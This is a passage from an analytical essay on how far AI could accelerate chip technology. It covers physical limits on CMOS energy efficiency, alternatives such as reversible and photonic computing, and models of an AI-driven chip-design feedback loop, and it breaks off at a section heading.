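The etching contest shows how much an accurate simulator would help. Each simulated trial took less than ten minutes on 16 processor cores. A blind guess has a 0.003% chance of being a working recipe, so finding one takes about 33,000 trials on average, which about 230 computers with 16 cores each could run in a day. If the simulator matched the real etching machine, blind guessing could therefore solve the $105,000 problem with no skill and hardly any wafers.

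Lam's simulator reproduces real etching only qualitatively. Its designers had to calibrate it with existing data, and little exists for a new material or structure. Kanarik and colleagues expect that even better models will need fresh measurements close to the target, where small interactions between settings matter most. Errors may also add up when engineers simulate a whole process, because each step starts from the result of the one before.

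Fried's argument would hold for a new node only if a simulator could predict measurements on wafers not used to calibrate it, across many consecutive steps, and reduce the number of wafer rounds. If a process needed eight consecutive 120-day rounds and simulation eliminated half of them, development would take 16 months less. Testing how transistors age and installing new machines would still take time. For comparison, Applied Materials plans to spend up to $4 billion on a research centre that aims to speed up process development by 30%, according to Electronic Design's *Applied Materials to Build $4 Billion Lab Focused on New Process Tech* (2023).

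TSMC's A14 process is maturing faster than N2 did, but it is unclear whether AI contributed. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (2026) reports that over 80% of A14 test memory chips worked in April 2026, more than two years before planned volume production. N2 reached that level in its April 2024 results, about a year and a half before production. Tom's Hardware attributes the faster progress at least partly to experience, since A14 is TSMC's second generation of gate-all-around transistors and N2 was the first. Simulation and AI may also have helped, but nobody has published a way to separate their effect from that of experience.

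The faster progress hasn't changed the schedule so far. TSMC still plans risk production of A14 in 2027 and volume production in 2028, nearly three years after N2, as Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*. DIGITIMES observed in 2022 that the gap between nodes was growing from two years to between two and a half and three. If A14 arrives early, TSMC's experience with the same kind of transistor in N2 would still be a good explanation. If an entirely new kind of transistor reached production after fewer rounds of test wafers than N2 needed, that would be much stronger evidence that simulation helped.

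## How far conventional chips can still improve

Better designs and better manufacturing both move chips closer to physical limits. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that conventional chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100 before reaching those limits. They use "conventional" to mean digital CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all processors. These circuits represent bits as electric charge and turn the energy of that charge into heat when they switch.

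### The minimum energy of a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit releases at least

E = k_B·T·ln 2

of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is certainly 0. The number of possible states has halved, so by the second law of thermodynamics disorder has to increase elsewhere, in the form of heat. At 300 kelvin the bound is 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules. It applies to resetting a memory cell, as *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) explains, and also to ordinary logic gates. When a NAND gate outputs 1, the output doesn't reveal which of three input combinations produced it.

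A working transistor needs much more energy than Landauer's bound, because heat can flip bits by accident. The chance that thermal noise carries a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly exp(−E/(k_B·T)), the same formula that governs leakage. At Landauer's bound, the chance is one in two. A chip like the H100, with 80 billion transistors of which a tenth switch in each cycle at 1.83 GHz, makes about 5×10²⁶ switches a year. To limit errors to one a year, the barrier has to be about 2.5×10⁻¹⁹ joules, nearly 90 times Landauer's bound.

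Ho and colleagues use a range of 3×10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, based on earlier analyses. By the same formula, about one switch in 1,400 would fail at the low end, so a chip running at that energy would need a lot of error correction.

### From one switch to one operation

The model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

E = Q·N + C·L·N·V²

Q is the energy used each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of switches per operation. Each switch also charges one wire of average length L, with capacitance C per unit length, to the supply voltage V. All ranges are for 4-bit arithmetic.

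| Quantity | Range | Effect on its energy term | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches per operation (N) | 30–3,000 | 100-fold, in both terms | Architects and circuit designers |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1–0.6 V | 36-fold | Foundry, partly designers |
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3×10⁻²⁰–10⁻¹⁸ J | 33-fold | Foundry |
| Wire length per switch (L) | 12.5–190 nm | 15-fold | Foundry, partly layout tools |
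| Capacitance per metre (C) | 2×10⁻¹¹–2×10⁻¹⁰ F | 10-fold | Mostly foundry |

Ho and colleagues base their count of switches on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers with 368 transistors. They reduce this to 300 because engineers can often save some transistors by designing the circuit as a whole. About a tenth of a chip's transistors typically switch in a given cycle, so the minimum is 30 switches. The maximum of 3,000 allows for ten times as many transistors, nearly all of them switching. The tenfold overhead is based on the H100, which has 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

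The researchers estimate that each switch in a current chip charges about 240 nanometres of wire, five times the spacing between transistor gates. The industry's roadmap projects that this spacing will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, and five times 38 gives the upper figure of 190 nanometres. The lower figure assumes transistors 2.5 nanometres wide, with gates about as long as one repeating unit of a silicon crystal. The low end of the capacitance range is also optimistic, because it allows a tenfold improvement when even a vacuum would give a factor of only about four.

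### The minimum supply voltage

The lowest voltage at which a CMOS gate can work at all is

V_min = 2·(k_B·T/q)·ln(1 + S/(ln 10·k_B·T/q))

where S is the gate voltage that changes leakage tenfold. For the ideal 60 millivolts, the logarithm is ln 2 and the result is 36 millivolts. (Ho and colleagues print the formula without the logarithm, but it is needed to get their 36 millivolts.) Below this voltage, a signal fades as it passes from gate to gate.

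At 36 millivolts, a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off, and the researchers doubt that complex logic could work with so small a difference. In one study they cite, a 16-by-16-bit multiplier used the least energy at about 0.2 volts. Below that, the gates become so slow that the extra leakage during each operation outweighs the saving from the lower voltage. They also cite an estimate that the practical minimum is 0.5 volts, with 0.2 volts needed to control leakage and another 0.3 to deliver enough current.

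The model leaves leakage out of the total. Eighty billion transistors would waste only about 0.01 watts at the 0.2 picoamperes per FinFET that Ho and colleagues cite. But transistors that leak so little need a high threshold voltage, which would make them extremely slow at a supply of 0.1 or 0.2 volts. The estimate is therefore probably too optimistic at the lowest voltages, and the researchers list this as something a better model should fix.

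### The estimate and current chips

Ho and colleagues drew random values, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from each of these ranges. The resulting estimates of the limit have a geometric mean of 4.7×10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Their standard deviation is about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so a limit of 10¹⁵ or 2×10¹⁶ would be unsurprising.

To compare this with the H100, which does 1.4×10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, they divided the limit by 16, the square of the fourfold difference in bit width. The result, 2.9×10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, is 207 times the H100's efficiency.

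OpenAI's Jalapeño does 4-bit arithmetic directly. ServeTheHome lists its speed as 13.4×10¹⁵ operations per second at 700 watts, which Shan and colleagues attribute to the revised version of the chip. That is 1.9×10¹³ operations per joule, and the estimated limit is 245 times higher. The gap therefore looks slightly larger than it was for the H100 four years earlier.

The conversion factor of 16 causes this odd result. With that factor, an H100 performs the equivalent of 2.3×10¹³ four-bit operations per joule, more than Jalapeño achieves. Real chips gain less from narrow formats. The H100 does 8-bit arithmetic only twice as fast as 16-bit. If going from 8-bit to 4-bit doubled the speed again, the factor would be 4 and the H100's gap would be about 820-fold. Jalapeño would then be 3.4 times as efficient as the H100, an improvement of 35% a year.

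| Chip and number format | Operations per joule | Factor to the estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, converted by 16 | 1.4×10¹² | 207 |
| H100, 16-bit, converted by 4 | 1.4×10¹² | 820 |
| Rubin, 16-bit, converted by 16 | 1.7–2.2×10¹² | 130–170 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 1.5–1.9×10¹³ | 240–310 |
| Jalapeño, 4-bit | 1.9×10¹³ | 245 |

The factor of 16 is reasonable for a multiplier on its own, but the chip also has to add the products, usually in a wider format, and the energy for moving numbers falls only in proportion to their width. The direct 4-bit comparison is the most useful for current chips because it needs no conversion. At 30% a year, a 245-fold improvement would take about 21 years.

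### How much of the gap designers can close

The number of switches per operation influences the estimate most, because it has the widest range and affects both terms. It is also the quantity designers control best. The formula roughly estimates what they could gain.

At 0.7 volts, with 240 nanometres of wire per switch and today's capacitance, charging one wire takes 0.024 femtojoules. Jalapeño uses 52 femtojoules per operation at its rated power, enough to charge 2,200 such wires. Reducing that to 300 wires, the middle of the model's range, would make the chip about seven times as efficient on the same manufacturing process. Moving to the roadmap's projected 0.6 volts and 190 nanometres would add a factor of only 1.7, for a combined improvement of about 13-fold. The remaining factor of nearly 20 would have to come from voltages, wires or insulators well beyond the roadmap, or from even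 fewer switches.

Even a sevenfold improvement is probably too much to expect from design alone. Three hundred switches are enough for little more than a bare multiplier, and arithmetic already accounted for 47% of the energy in Nvidia's experimental accelerator. AI could help by finding simpler arithmetic circuits or architectures that move less data. Better layout would help much less, since shortening wires by 6% reduces only the energy used by the wires, by the same 6%.

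The estimate also leaves out most of the energy for memory, because it takes its wire lengths from the arithmetic unit. Reading from high-bandwidth memory takes about 6.5 picojoules per bit, or 26 picojoules for a 4-bit number. Jalapeño can do 500 operations with that energy, and a chip at the estimated limit could do 120,000. Unless memory improves too, or programs reuse each number they read far more often, a complete system will improve much less than its arithmetic does.

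Cost could stop progress even earlier. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 bought for $30,000 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If a lower voltage halved both its speed and its energy per operation, the owner would need a second $30,000 chip to do the same work and would save $1,500 on electricity. Lowering the voltage is more worthwhile when power is scarce. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI designs for performance per watt because power, rather than budget or floor space, limits its data centres.

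### A much higher limit

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, think far more progress is possible. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) accept that the current type of chip can improve by a factor of about 200, but they estimate a total factor of about a million if technology approaches Landauer's bound.

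Landauer's bound permits at most 3×10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. If each 8-bit operation takes ten erasures, as one self-described rough research note assumes, the limit is 3×10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times the 10¹³ the note assumes for today's chips.

Converted to 8-bit operations, the limit from Ho and colleagues is about 1.2×10¹⁵ operations per joule, some 25,000 times lower than the limit from Davidson and colleagues. Most of the difference comes from two assumptions. Davidson and colleagues use Landauer's minimum energy for each bit, while Ho and colleagues use a range whose middle is 60 times higher to make switching reliable. Davidson and colleagues also count ten erasures per operation, while the model from Ho and colleagues, scaled to 8 bits, has about 1,200 switches, a further factor of 120. The remaining factor of about four comes from wires, which Davidson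 and colleagues leave out, and from the way the random draws combine.

Meeting the assumption of ten erasures would require the biggest change in how chips work. Davidson and colleagues count eight of the ten because an operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one. This covers the information lost between input and output, but many gates inside an ordinary multiplier also erase information. Keeping the total near ten would require reversible logic inside the multiplier, although they present the figure as a limit for non-reversible computing.

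*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a central limit of 5×10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, which is closer to the lower estimate. It also considers values up to 25 times higher or lower, a range of two standard deviations each way. It seems to apply this limit to training runs usually counted in 16-bit operations, which would make the limit 4 to 16 times too high. Neither *GATE* nor the Forethought essay tests the original parameter ranges, so they don't independently confirm the estimate.

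### Reversible computing

A computer that never erases information can avoid Landauer's bound. Landauer considered a machine that kept a record of every step, but the record would quickly fill its memory. His colleague Charles Bennett found a solution in 1973 (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The machine computes forwards, stores the answer, then runs the calculation backwards, which undoes the intermediate results instead of erasing them. This roughly doubles the number of steps, and the machine still needs extra memory while it works.

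Current chips use far more energy than Landauer's bound, so they would benefit mainly from adiabatic switching, which means changing voltages gradually. An ordinary gate loses half of C·V² each time it charges a wire, where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the supply voltage. If the supply instead rises over a time t much longer than R·C, where R is the resistance, the loss is only about (R·C/t)·C·V². The circuit can later return the charge to the supply, but this requires a record of which wires are charged. Adiabatic switching therefore works best with reversible logic, which preserves that information.

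Doubling t halves the energy per operation. Hannah Earley, a cofounder of the London startup Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy by a factor of four. That factor is correct for power, because the chip also does half as many operations per second. Two slowed chips can do the work of one full-speed chip with half the power, but they need twice the silicon.

Vaire has built a test chip called Ice River on a 22-nanometre process. In August 2025 it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip for the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports a similar 1.41-fold saving for the chip's adder at 500 MHz, and a 1.77-fold saving for a simple array of capacitors. Simulations had predicted a twofold saving. Kahn (2025) reported in *Startup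 working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI* that Vaire had also claimed a 50% saving from initial tests.

These savings appear to be relative to driving the circuits with abrupt voltage changes, so they don't show that Ice River's adder beats the best conventional one. Earley told eeNews Europe that the logic on the first chip was deliberately simple and unoptimised, and that the company would aim for competitive power, performance and area with the second. A 30% saving is about what a company currently gets from moving to the next manufacturing node.

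Simulations of newer transistors show larger gains. In *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic*, Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial (2026) found that adiabatic logic in TSMC's 16-nanometre process cut energy use by a factor of up to 3.83 in single gates and up to 5.3 in an adder, compared with ordinary circuits. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) traces some of the remaining energy loss in such circuits to the threshold voltage and to needless charging of the output. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a different kind of circuit that would recycle 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, but this figure also appears to come from a model.

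Reversible circuits also need extra wires, produce unneeded outputs, and spend time undoing calculations. *RENESIS* (2026) presents a design tool that compares this overhead with the energy recovered in each circuit, because a large saving per gate does little to reduce total energy use if the circuit needs many more gates. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that the technology would take a long time to become mainstream.

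### Computing with light and analog memory

Light can multiply a list of numbers by a matrix as it passes through suitably arranged optical components. For a matrix with N rows and columns, this replaces N² electronic multiplications, but a chip still has to convert N inputs into light and N outputs back into digital signals. Larger matrices spread the overhead of each conversion over more multiplications.

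Reported efficiencies of photonic processors vary widely depending on what researchers count. *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) gives 160 trillion operations per joule for the Taichi processor, counting only what happens on the chip. It gives 4.21 trillion for PACE, a packaged accelerator that handles 64-by-64 matrices, or 2.38 trillion with the lasers included. Rubin does 8 to 10 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, three to four times as many as PACE with its lasers. *LightMat-HP* (2026) reports 0.039 trillion floating-point operations per joule for a system whose overhead comes mainly from conversion and digital logic.

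The review *Metadevices that compute* (2026) cites an optical system that processes image frames at 74,800 trillion operations per joule, 16 times the estimated limit for digital CMOS. Such results come from systems that do almost everything optically and eliminate conversion steps, so they are of little use for predicting the efficiency of running a language model, whose data are electronic. The review puts the natural precision of such analog hardware at 4 to 8 bits and describes an overall energy advantage as promising but unproven. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) also warns that published figures often account for lasers, converters and calibration differently.

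Companies have found it easier to use light to connect chips than to compute with it. Lightmatter began with an optical processor, but its recent products are mostly optical links, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). One of these products carries 114 terabits per second in total.

Analog in-memory computing avoids moving a neural network's weights. Each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance, and a voltage on the cell produces a current equal to the product of the two. Currents on a shared wire add up. IBM measured up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule on a 14-nanometre chip of this kind in 2023. The startup EnCharge AI advertised about 24 trillion for a chip it announced in May 2025, roughly three times Rubin's 8-bit figure, though this is the manufacturer's own specification. Noise and conversion to digital signals also limit these designs.

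Extropic (2026) is developing chips that use the random fluctuations of transistors to draw samples from probability distributions. It claims efficiency gains of "orders of magnitude" over graphics chips on some generative tasks, but its announcement includes no measurements to support this. In July 2026 the company signed a letter of intent for up to $75 million of US government funding.

### New channels and colder chips

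A channel made of a different material could let transistors shrink further. In April 2025, researchers at Fudan University reported a 32-bit processor with 5,900 transistors made of molybdenum disulphide, a semiconductor three atoms thick. It ran at only a few kilohertz or less. Such thin channels help the gate control leakage over shorter distances, which could also shorten wires, but they do not remove the 60-millivolt limit.

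Like that limit, Landauer's bound falls in proportion to temperature, but even an ideal refrigerator uses energy. For each joule of heat the chip releases, the chip and an ideal refrigerator together use T_room/T_chip joules, or 3.9 joules at 77 kelvin. This exactly cancels the 3.9-fold reduction in Landauer's bound, so cooling can't reduce the minimum total energy for erasing a bit.

Chips far above that bound can still benefit from the lower voltages that cooling allows. The IBM circuits that used 2.5 times less energy at −50 °C would still use about 1.9 times less after adding the energy used by an ideal refrigerator, and a real refrigerator would reduce the gain further.

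Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance but typically run near 4 kelvin, where even an ideal refrigerator raises total energy use about 75-fold. In October 2026, Brookhaven National Laboratory and the startup Great Sky reported tests of a superconducting chip on data from a fusion experiment. The chip kept up with a million samples per second, according to ExecutiveGov's *Brookhaven-Led Team Tests Superconducting AI Chip* (2026). Great Sky claims significant advantages in speed and energy efficiency in its announcement, *Great Sky’s High-Speed AI Chips Analyze Fusion Plasmas* (Business News This Week), but neither account includes an energy measurement. The partners plan to show a neural network ten times larger in the coming months.

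## Faster growth, or the same gains earlier?

If conventional chips can become about 200 times as efficient, they have seven or eight doublings left. AI might only make those doublings happen sooner, or it might help engineers go beyond them. The outcome depends on which part of chip development AI speeds up, and a few simple models show how much it varies.

### A smaller circuit

Suppose an AI tool makes an arithmetic unit 10% smaller, as OpenAI reports for Jalapeño's matrix unit. The same area then holds 1/0.9, or 1.11, times as many units. Epoch AI puts recent growth in performance per dollar at 49% a year. At that rate, the industry normally needs

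ln(1.11)/ln(1.49) ≈ 0.26 years

or about three months, to improve by the same factor. If these units fill only 30% of the chip, the whole chip shrinks by 3%, which is worth less than a month. This is a one-off gain, and later growth is no faster than before.

A tool that found another 10% in savings every generation would raise growth from the long-run rate of 32% a year to about 39%, assuming a new generation every two years. But it would have to keep finding savings in circuits that it had already optimised. The cache experiment at Berkeley isn't encouraging, since AlphaEvolve gained much less on the heavily studied benchmarks.

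### A shorter project

Suppose a company releases a new chip every year, using several teams whose 30-month projects overlap, and AI cuts each project to 21 months. The company still releases one chip a year, but each team can start nine months later and use nine months' more progress. At 49% a year, this makes every chip 1.49^0.75, or about 1.35, times as good as it would have been. The lead stays at nine months, so after a single jump, growth continues at 49% a year.

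A factor of 1.35 is probably too high. A chip released in 2028 can use the manufacturing process available in 2028 however long its design took, so a shorter project mainly lets the chip use newer ideas about architecture and software. If new processes supply half of the growth, the factor is only about 1.16.

Shorter projects raise the growth rate if a team has to finish one chip and learn from it before starting the next. A startup with one team is closer to this case than Nvidia is. If each chip is twice as good as the last, a 30-month project gives growth of 32% a year and a 21-month project gives 49%. But the higher rate requires each chip to still be twice as good, even though the engineers have had less time to invent anything and the foundry may not have a new process ready.

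### Faster research under a fixed ceiling

AI could also speed up the research behind each new generation. Energy efficiency can rise 207-fold from the H100's level before it reaches the limit estimated by Ho and colleagues. At 40% a year, this takes ln(207)/ln(1.4), or about 16 years. If AI doubled the logarithmic growth rate, efficiency would rise 96% a year and reach the same limit in about 8 years.

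The years in between still matter a lot. After eight years, efficiency is 207 times the starting level on the faster path and 14 times on the slower one, so the faster path gives users 14 times as much computing from the same electricity. The lead then shrinks to nothing over the next eight years.

Real growth would probably slow well before it reached the ceiling. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to the remaining share of the headroom, measured on a logarithmic scale. After 16 years, the slower path would have gained a factor of 29 and the faster one a factor of about 100. A gradual slowdown therefore makes the benefit of faster research last longer.

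The ceiling applies to energy per operation, not to cost. A buyer who pays $30,000 for an H100 and $3,000 for its electricity would get 5.5 times as much computing per dollar if cheaper manufacturing cut the chip's price to $3,000, even with no change in energy efficiency. Performance per dollar could therefore keep growing for some time after energy efficiency stops improving.

### A ceiling that research moves

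If AI also helped make reversible computing or some other successor practical, the ceiling would rise. The table compares the models, using 40% annual growth as the baseline. The last row uses Forethought's estimate that chips could improve by six orders of magnitude in total.

| What AI changes | Gain after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.4 | 29 | 207 |
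| Circuits 10% smaller, once | 6.0 | 32 | 207 |
| Projects nine months shorter | 6.9 | 37 | 207 |
| Growth rate doubled | 29 | 207 | 207 |
| Growth rate doubled and ceiling raised to a million | 29 | 840 | 700,000 |

The last two rows are identical for the first five years, so rapid progress over a few years would be poor evidence that AI had raised the ceiling.

The last row also requires the successor to be ready when conventional chips reach their ceiling, which takes eight years at the doubled rate. New kinds of chip technology usually take 10 to 15 years to go from idea to product. If AI doubles the pace of conventional improvement but the successor still takes 15 years, chips reach the ceiling after 8 years and stay there for 7. By then, the slower path has gained a factor of 156 and has nearly caught up. To avoid that wait, AI would have to speed up the successor as much as it speeds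 up conventional chip development, but the successor depends far more on laboratory work.

### The chip-technology feedback loop

The strongest case for lasting acceleration relies on a feedback loop. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, imagine that AI does all the research and design work now done by people at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML (the Dutch maker of lithography machines) and similar companies. Better chips then run more and better AI systems, which design still better chips.

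Feedback alone doesn't make progress accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Davidson and colleagues use a number called r, the number of times output doubles when the total research input to date doubles. If r is 1, growth is steady, because doubling past research doubles both the new work needed to add another 1% and the work the chips provide. If r is above 1, the work the chips provide more than doubles, and growth speeds up. As an example of accelerating growth, Davidson and colleagues point to the human population, which took 1,100 years to double from 200 million but 40 years to double from 3.2 billion.

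In the simplest version of this model, each doubling takes 2^−(1−1/r) times as long as the one before. When r is 4, this factor is 0.59, so the doublings come faster and faster. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

Davidson and colleagues estimate r for chip technology in several steps.

1. History suggests about 5 when all inputs to hardware research double together.
2. They assume that human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, which reduces r to 3.
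3. A chip that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers and can also train a more capable model. They count this as roughly two doublings of research labour, which raises r to 6.
4. Good ideas get scarcer over time, so they lower it to about 4.
5. They lower it again, by an amount they don't give, because experts think the current kind of chip is approaching its limits. They still expect r to be "comfortably above 1".

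A self-described rough research note estimates about a 65% chance that the feedback loop from AI-designed chips would by itself produce accelerating progress, leaving out human obstacles such as regulation. Adding the feedback from AI that improves its own software raises the estimate to 75%. The note also says that acceleration can only be one part of an S-shaped curve.

Suppose r is 4, growth starts at 40% a year and the ceiling is 207-fold. Chips would reach the ceiling in about 5 years instead of 16. But the seventh doubling would take only about a month, while a 2-nanometre wafer typically needs four months to get through the factory. If each doubling takes at least a year, reaching the ceiling takes about 9 years. If each takes at least two years, there is almost no acceleration. The time needed to make and install chips can therefore matter more than the exact value of r.

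AI researchers also need enough copies of a better chip before it helps them. If a company buys the same number of chips each year and keeps them for five years, switching to a chip twice as fast raises its total computing power by 20% in the first year.

### Five doublings per doubling of effort

The 5 in the first step comes from Tom Davidson's earlier *Takeoff speeds report*. It estimates that computing per dollar has recently grown by about 25% a year, five times as fast as real spending on hardware research, which has grown by about 5%. Davidson describes the numbers in that part of the report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

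Economists found nearly the same ratio with better data on a different quantity. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues added up research spending at 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, weighted by how much of it concerned semiconductors, and divided by the wages of skilled workers to get an "effective number of researchers". That number rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year, while the number of transistors on a processor chip doubled about every two years.

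The ratio follows from counting doublings. An 18-fold rise in effort is 4.2 doublings. In the same 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times, which is 5.1 times for every doubling of effort. The yearly rates give the same result, since 35% divided by 6.8% is also 5.1. (The 35% is a continuous rate and corresponds to 41% from one year to the next.)

The ratio varies somewhat with the measure of research spending. Effort rose 8-fold in the narrowest industry-wide measure and 26-fold in the broadest, which gives 7.2 and 4.6 doublings of transistor count per doubling of effort, respectively. Counting only Intel would give about 2.5, but Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so most of its 347-fold increase reflects the growth of one company.

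Bloom and colleagues emphasise that research productivity, meaning percentage growth per researcher, fell by a factor of 18. With a constant number of researchers, their equation implies that growth would drop from 35% to about 21% a year within a decade. But their evidence also gives grounds for optimism, because chips have the mildest diminishing returns of all the cases for which they report an estimate. For the US economy as a whole, by comparison, doubling research effort brings only about 0.3 doublings of productivity.

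An Equitable Growth article objects to treating constant percentage growth as the natural measure of progress. Going from 32 million to 64 million times the density of 1970 adds far more transistors than the first doubling did, so it isn't surprising that the later doubling takes more researchers. This is a fair objection to the phrase "harder to find", but it doesn't affect the ratio of five, which only compares how often two quantities doubled.

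The equation also shows why feedback matters. If AI doubles the research workforce once, and the workforce then grows 6.8% a year as before, density growth jumps from 35% to 70%, falls to about 47% after ten years and 40% after twenty, and eventually returns to 35%. Chips end up five doublings, or ten years, ahead of the old path. That is a very large gain, but it is the same progress arriving earlier. Growth stays higher only if the workforce keeps growing faster than 6.8% a year, as it would with the feedback loop.

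A sudden expansion might also achieve less than these figures imply. Bloom and colleagues note that doubling research in one year could duplicate more work than a gradual increase would. A million copies of one AI model, all starting with the same ideas, could make this worse.

### Does the ratio still hold?

Most of the period that Bloom and colleagues studied came before Dennard scaling ended. Doubling the density no longer speeds up the clock as it did then. Even if the ratio for transistor counts stayed the same, the same research would produce less performance than it used to.

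The ratio also depends on the kind of progress measured. The table uses the growth rates reported earlier, converted to continuous rates. Because the data on research effort stop in 2014, the last two columns show the ratio under two assumptions about how fast effort has grown since then.

| What grows | Growth a year | Ratio if effort grows 6.8% a year | Ratio if effort grows 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
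| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 35% | 5.1 | – |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, since the early 2010s | 28% | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Energy efficiency of AI chips, recent | 26% | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Density of TSMC's processes, N3E to A14 | 6% | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The ratio now appears to be about 1 or lower for transistor density, the quantity behind the famous result. Performance per dollar and energy efficiency have held up much better, and these are the measures that matter for the feedback loop, because AI researchers need computing power rather than transistors as such.

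Even so, the higher ratios probably overstate what future research will bring. On a logarithmic scale, narrower number formats account for about 40% of the 4,800-fold speed gain in Dally's breakdown, and the numbers AI chips use can't be halved in width many more times. The 15% in the last column is only an illustration, but research effort may well be growing that fast. The *Takeoff speeds report* guesses that real hardware investment would eventually grow by about 17% a year once governments and companies recognised AI's economic potential. A ratio somewhat below 2 leaves far less margin than a ratio of 5, even before allowing for the smaller gains left from narrower formats.

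### Can thinking replace wafers?

Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of effective researchers by dividing total research spending by a wage, so money spent on test wafers and laboratory machines counts as researchers too. When effort doubled in their historical data, companies typically had more wafers and tools as well as more engineers. AI labour would increase the amount of thinking without adding wafers or tools.

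Davidson and colleagues allow for this when they multiply 5 by 60%. The calculation fits a formula in which research input is T^0.6·X^0.4, where T is the amount of thinking and X the amount of experimental work. In this formula, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. A laboratory with half the wafers would need about 1.6 times as much thinking to get the same results, and one with a hundredth of the wafers would need about 22 times as much.

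If experiments are harder to replace, one standard alternative formula for research input is 1/(0.6/T + 0.4/X), with T and X both set to 1 today. The table shows how research input changes when thinking increases and experiments don't.

| Increase in thinking | Research input if substitution is easy | Research input if it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 100-fold | 16 | 2.5 |
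| Unlimited | unlimited | 2.5 |

The two formulas give almost the same result when labour doubles, so past data with modest changes in the mix of inputs would hardly distinguish them. But they give very different results for the huge increases in AI labour that the feedback loop involves. Under the second formula, the loop breaks because research input can never rise more than 2.5-fold above what the supply of experiments allows.

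The 2.5-fold limit would still allow a large one-time gain. If each doubling of effort still produced five doublings of output, a 2.5-fold increase in effort would eventually put chips about 6.6 doublings ahead of the old path. If each doubling of effort produced two doublings of output, the lead would be 2.6 doublings.

There are general reasons to expect the second formula to be closer to the truth. The economic model in *Hardware and software* (2024), published by Brookings, divides production into physical action and the instructions that direct it. Robots can replace human hands and programs can replace human thinking, but the model treats physical action and instructions as essential complements. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) similarly describes chip design as mainly intellectual work and chip manufacturing as mainly physical work.

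Still, companies can sometimes run fewer experiments by thinking more, as Lam's etching contest showed for one manufacturing step. Neither formula has direct support from an experiment in which a chip company greatly increased its research labour and kept its laboratories the same.

### Tools and factories take years

Some improvements in chip technology also need new machines. When ASML improves its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, it has to build the new ones and chipmakers have to install them before any chip benefits. This could delay the whole loop, however fast AI does the research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the same three authors, acknowledges the problem. It gives times of about three months to train a new AI model, many months to bring new chip technology into factories and make a stock of chips, and years to build a new factory.

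The paper's first reply is a prediction that AI will automate the fastest parts first, such as software and chip design, and then use the resulting progress to shorten the slower steps. Its second reply is that the slowest steps, such as basic materials science, contribute only a small part of the progress.

The second reply doesn't help with lithography, because the same paper lists ASML's research, along with chip design, among the larger sources of progress. So the argument depends on the first reply, which is plausible for delays that come from planning, debugging or waiting in queues. It is less convincing for the time it takes to build and install a large precision machine, unless AI also controls robots that can do the work.

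Chip design can improve without new lithography, but probably not for long. If better architecture and circuits could make a chip at most about seven times as efficient on the same manufacturing process, they would offer fewer than three doublings. After that, the loop would need new processes, which require test wafers and machines.

Factories limit the number of chips as well as their quality. The *Takeoff speeds report* says the semiconductor industry spends about $70 billion a year on research and about $130 billion on factories and equipment. AI researchers could reduce the second amount only indirectly, by inventing cheaper factories. Davidson infers from construction times that the number of factories could double every two to five years. He guesses that the world's output of chips could grow at 22% a year in an all-out effort, doubling about every three years. He compares this with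 growth of 20 to 45% a year in wartime munitions production, which has a much simpler supply chain.

Forethought treats the building of factories by AI and robots as a separate feedback loop, and gives it an 80% chance of producing acceleration by itself. Its reasoning is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. This loop would remove the physical bottleneck, but it requires much more than AI that designs chips. Forethought expects it to come last and have the longest delays.

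### How forecasters treat hardware

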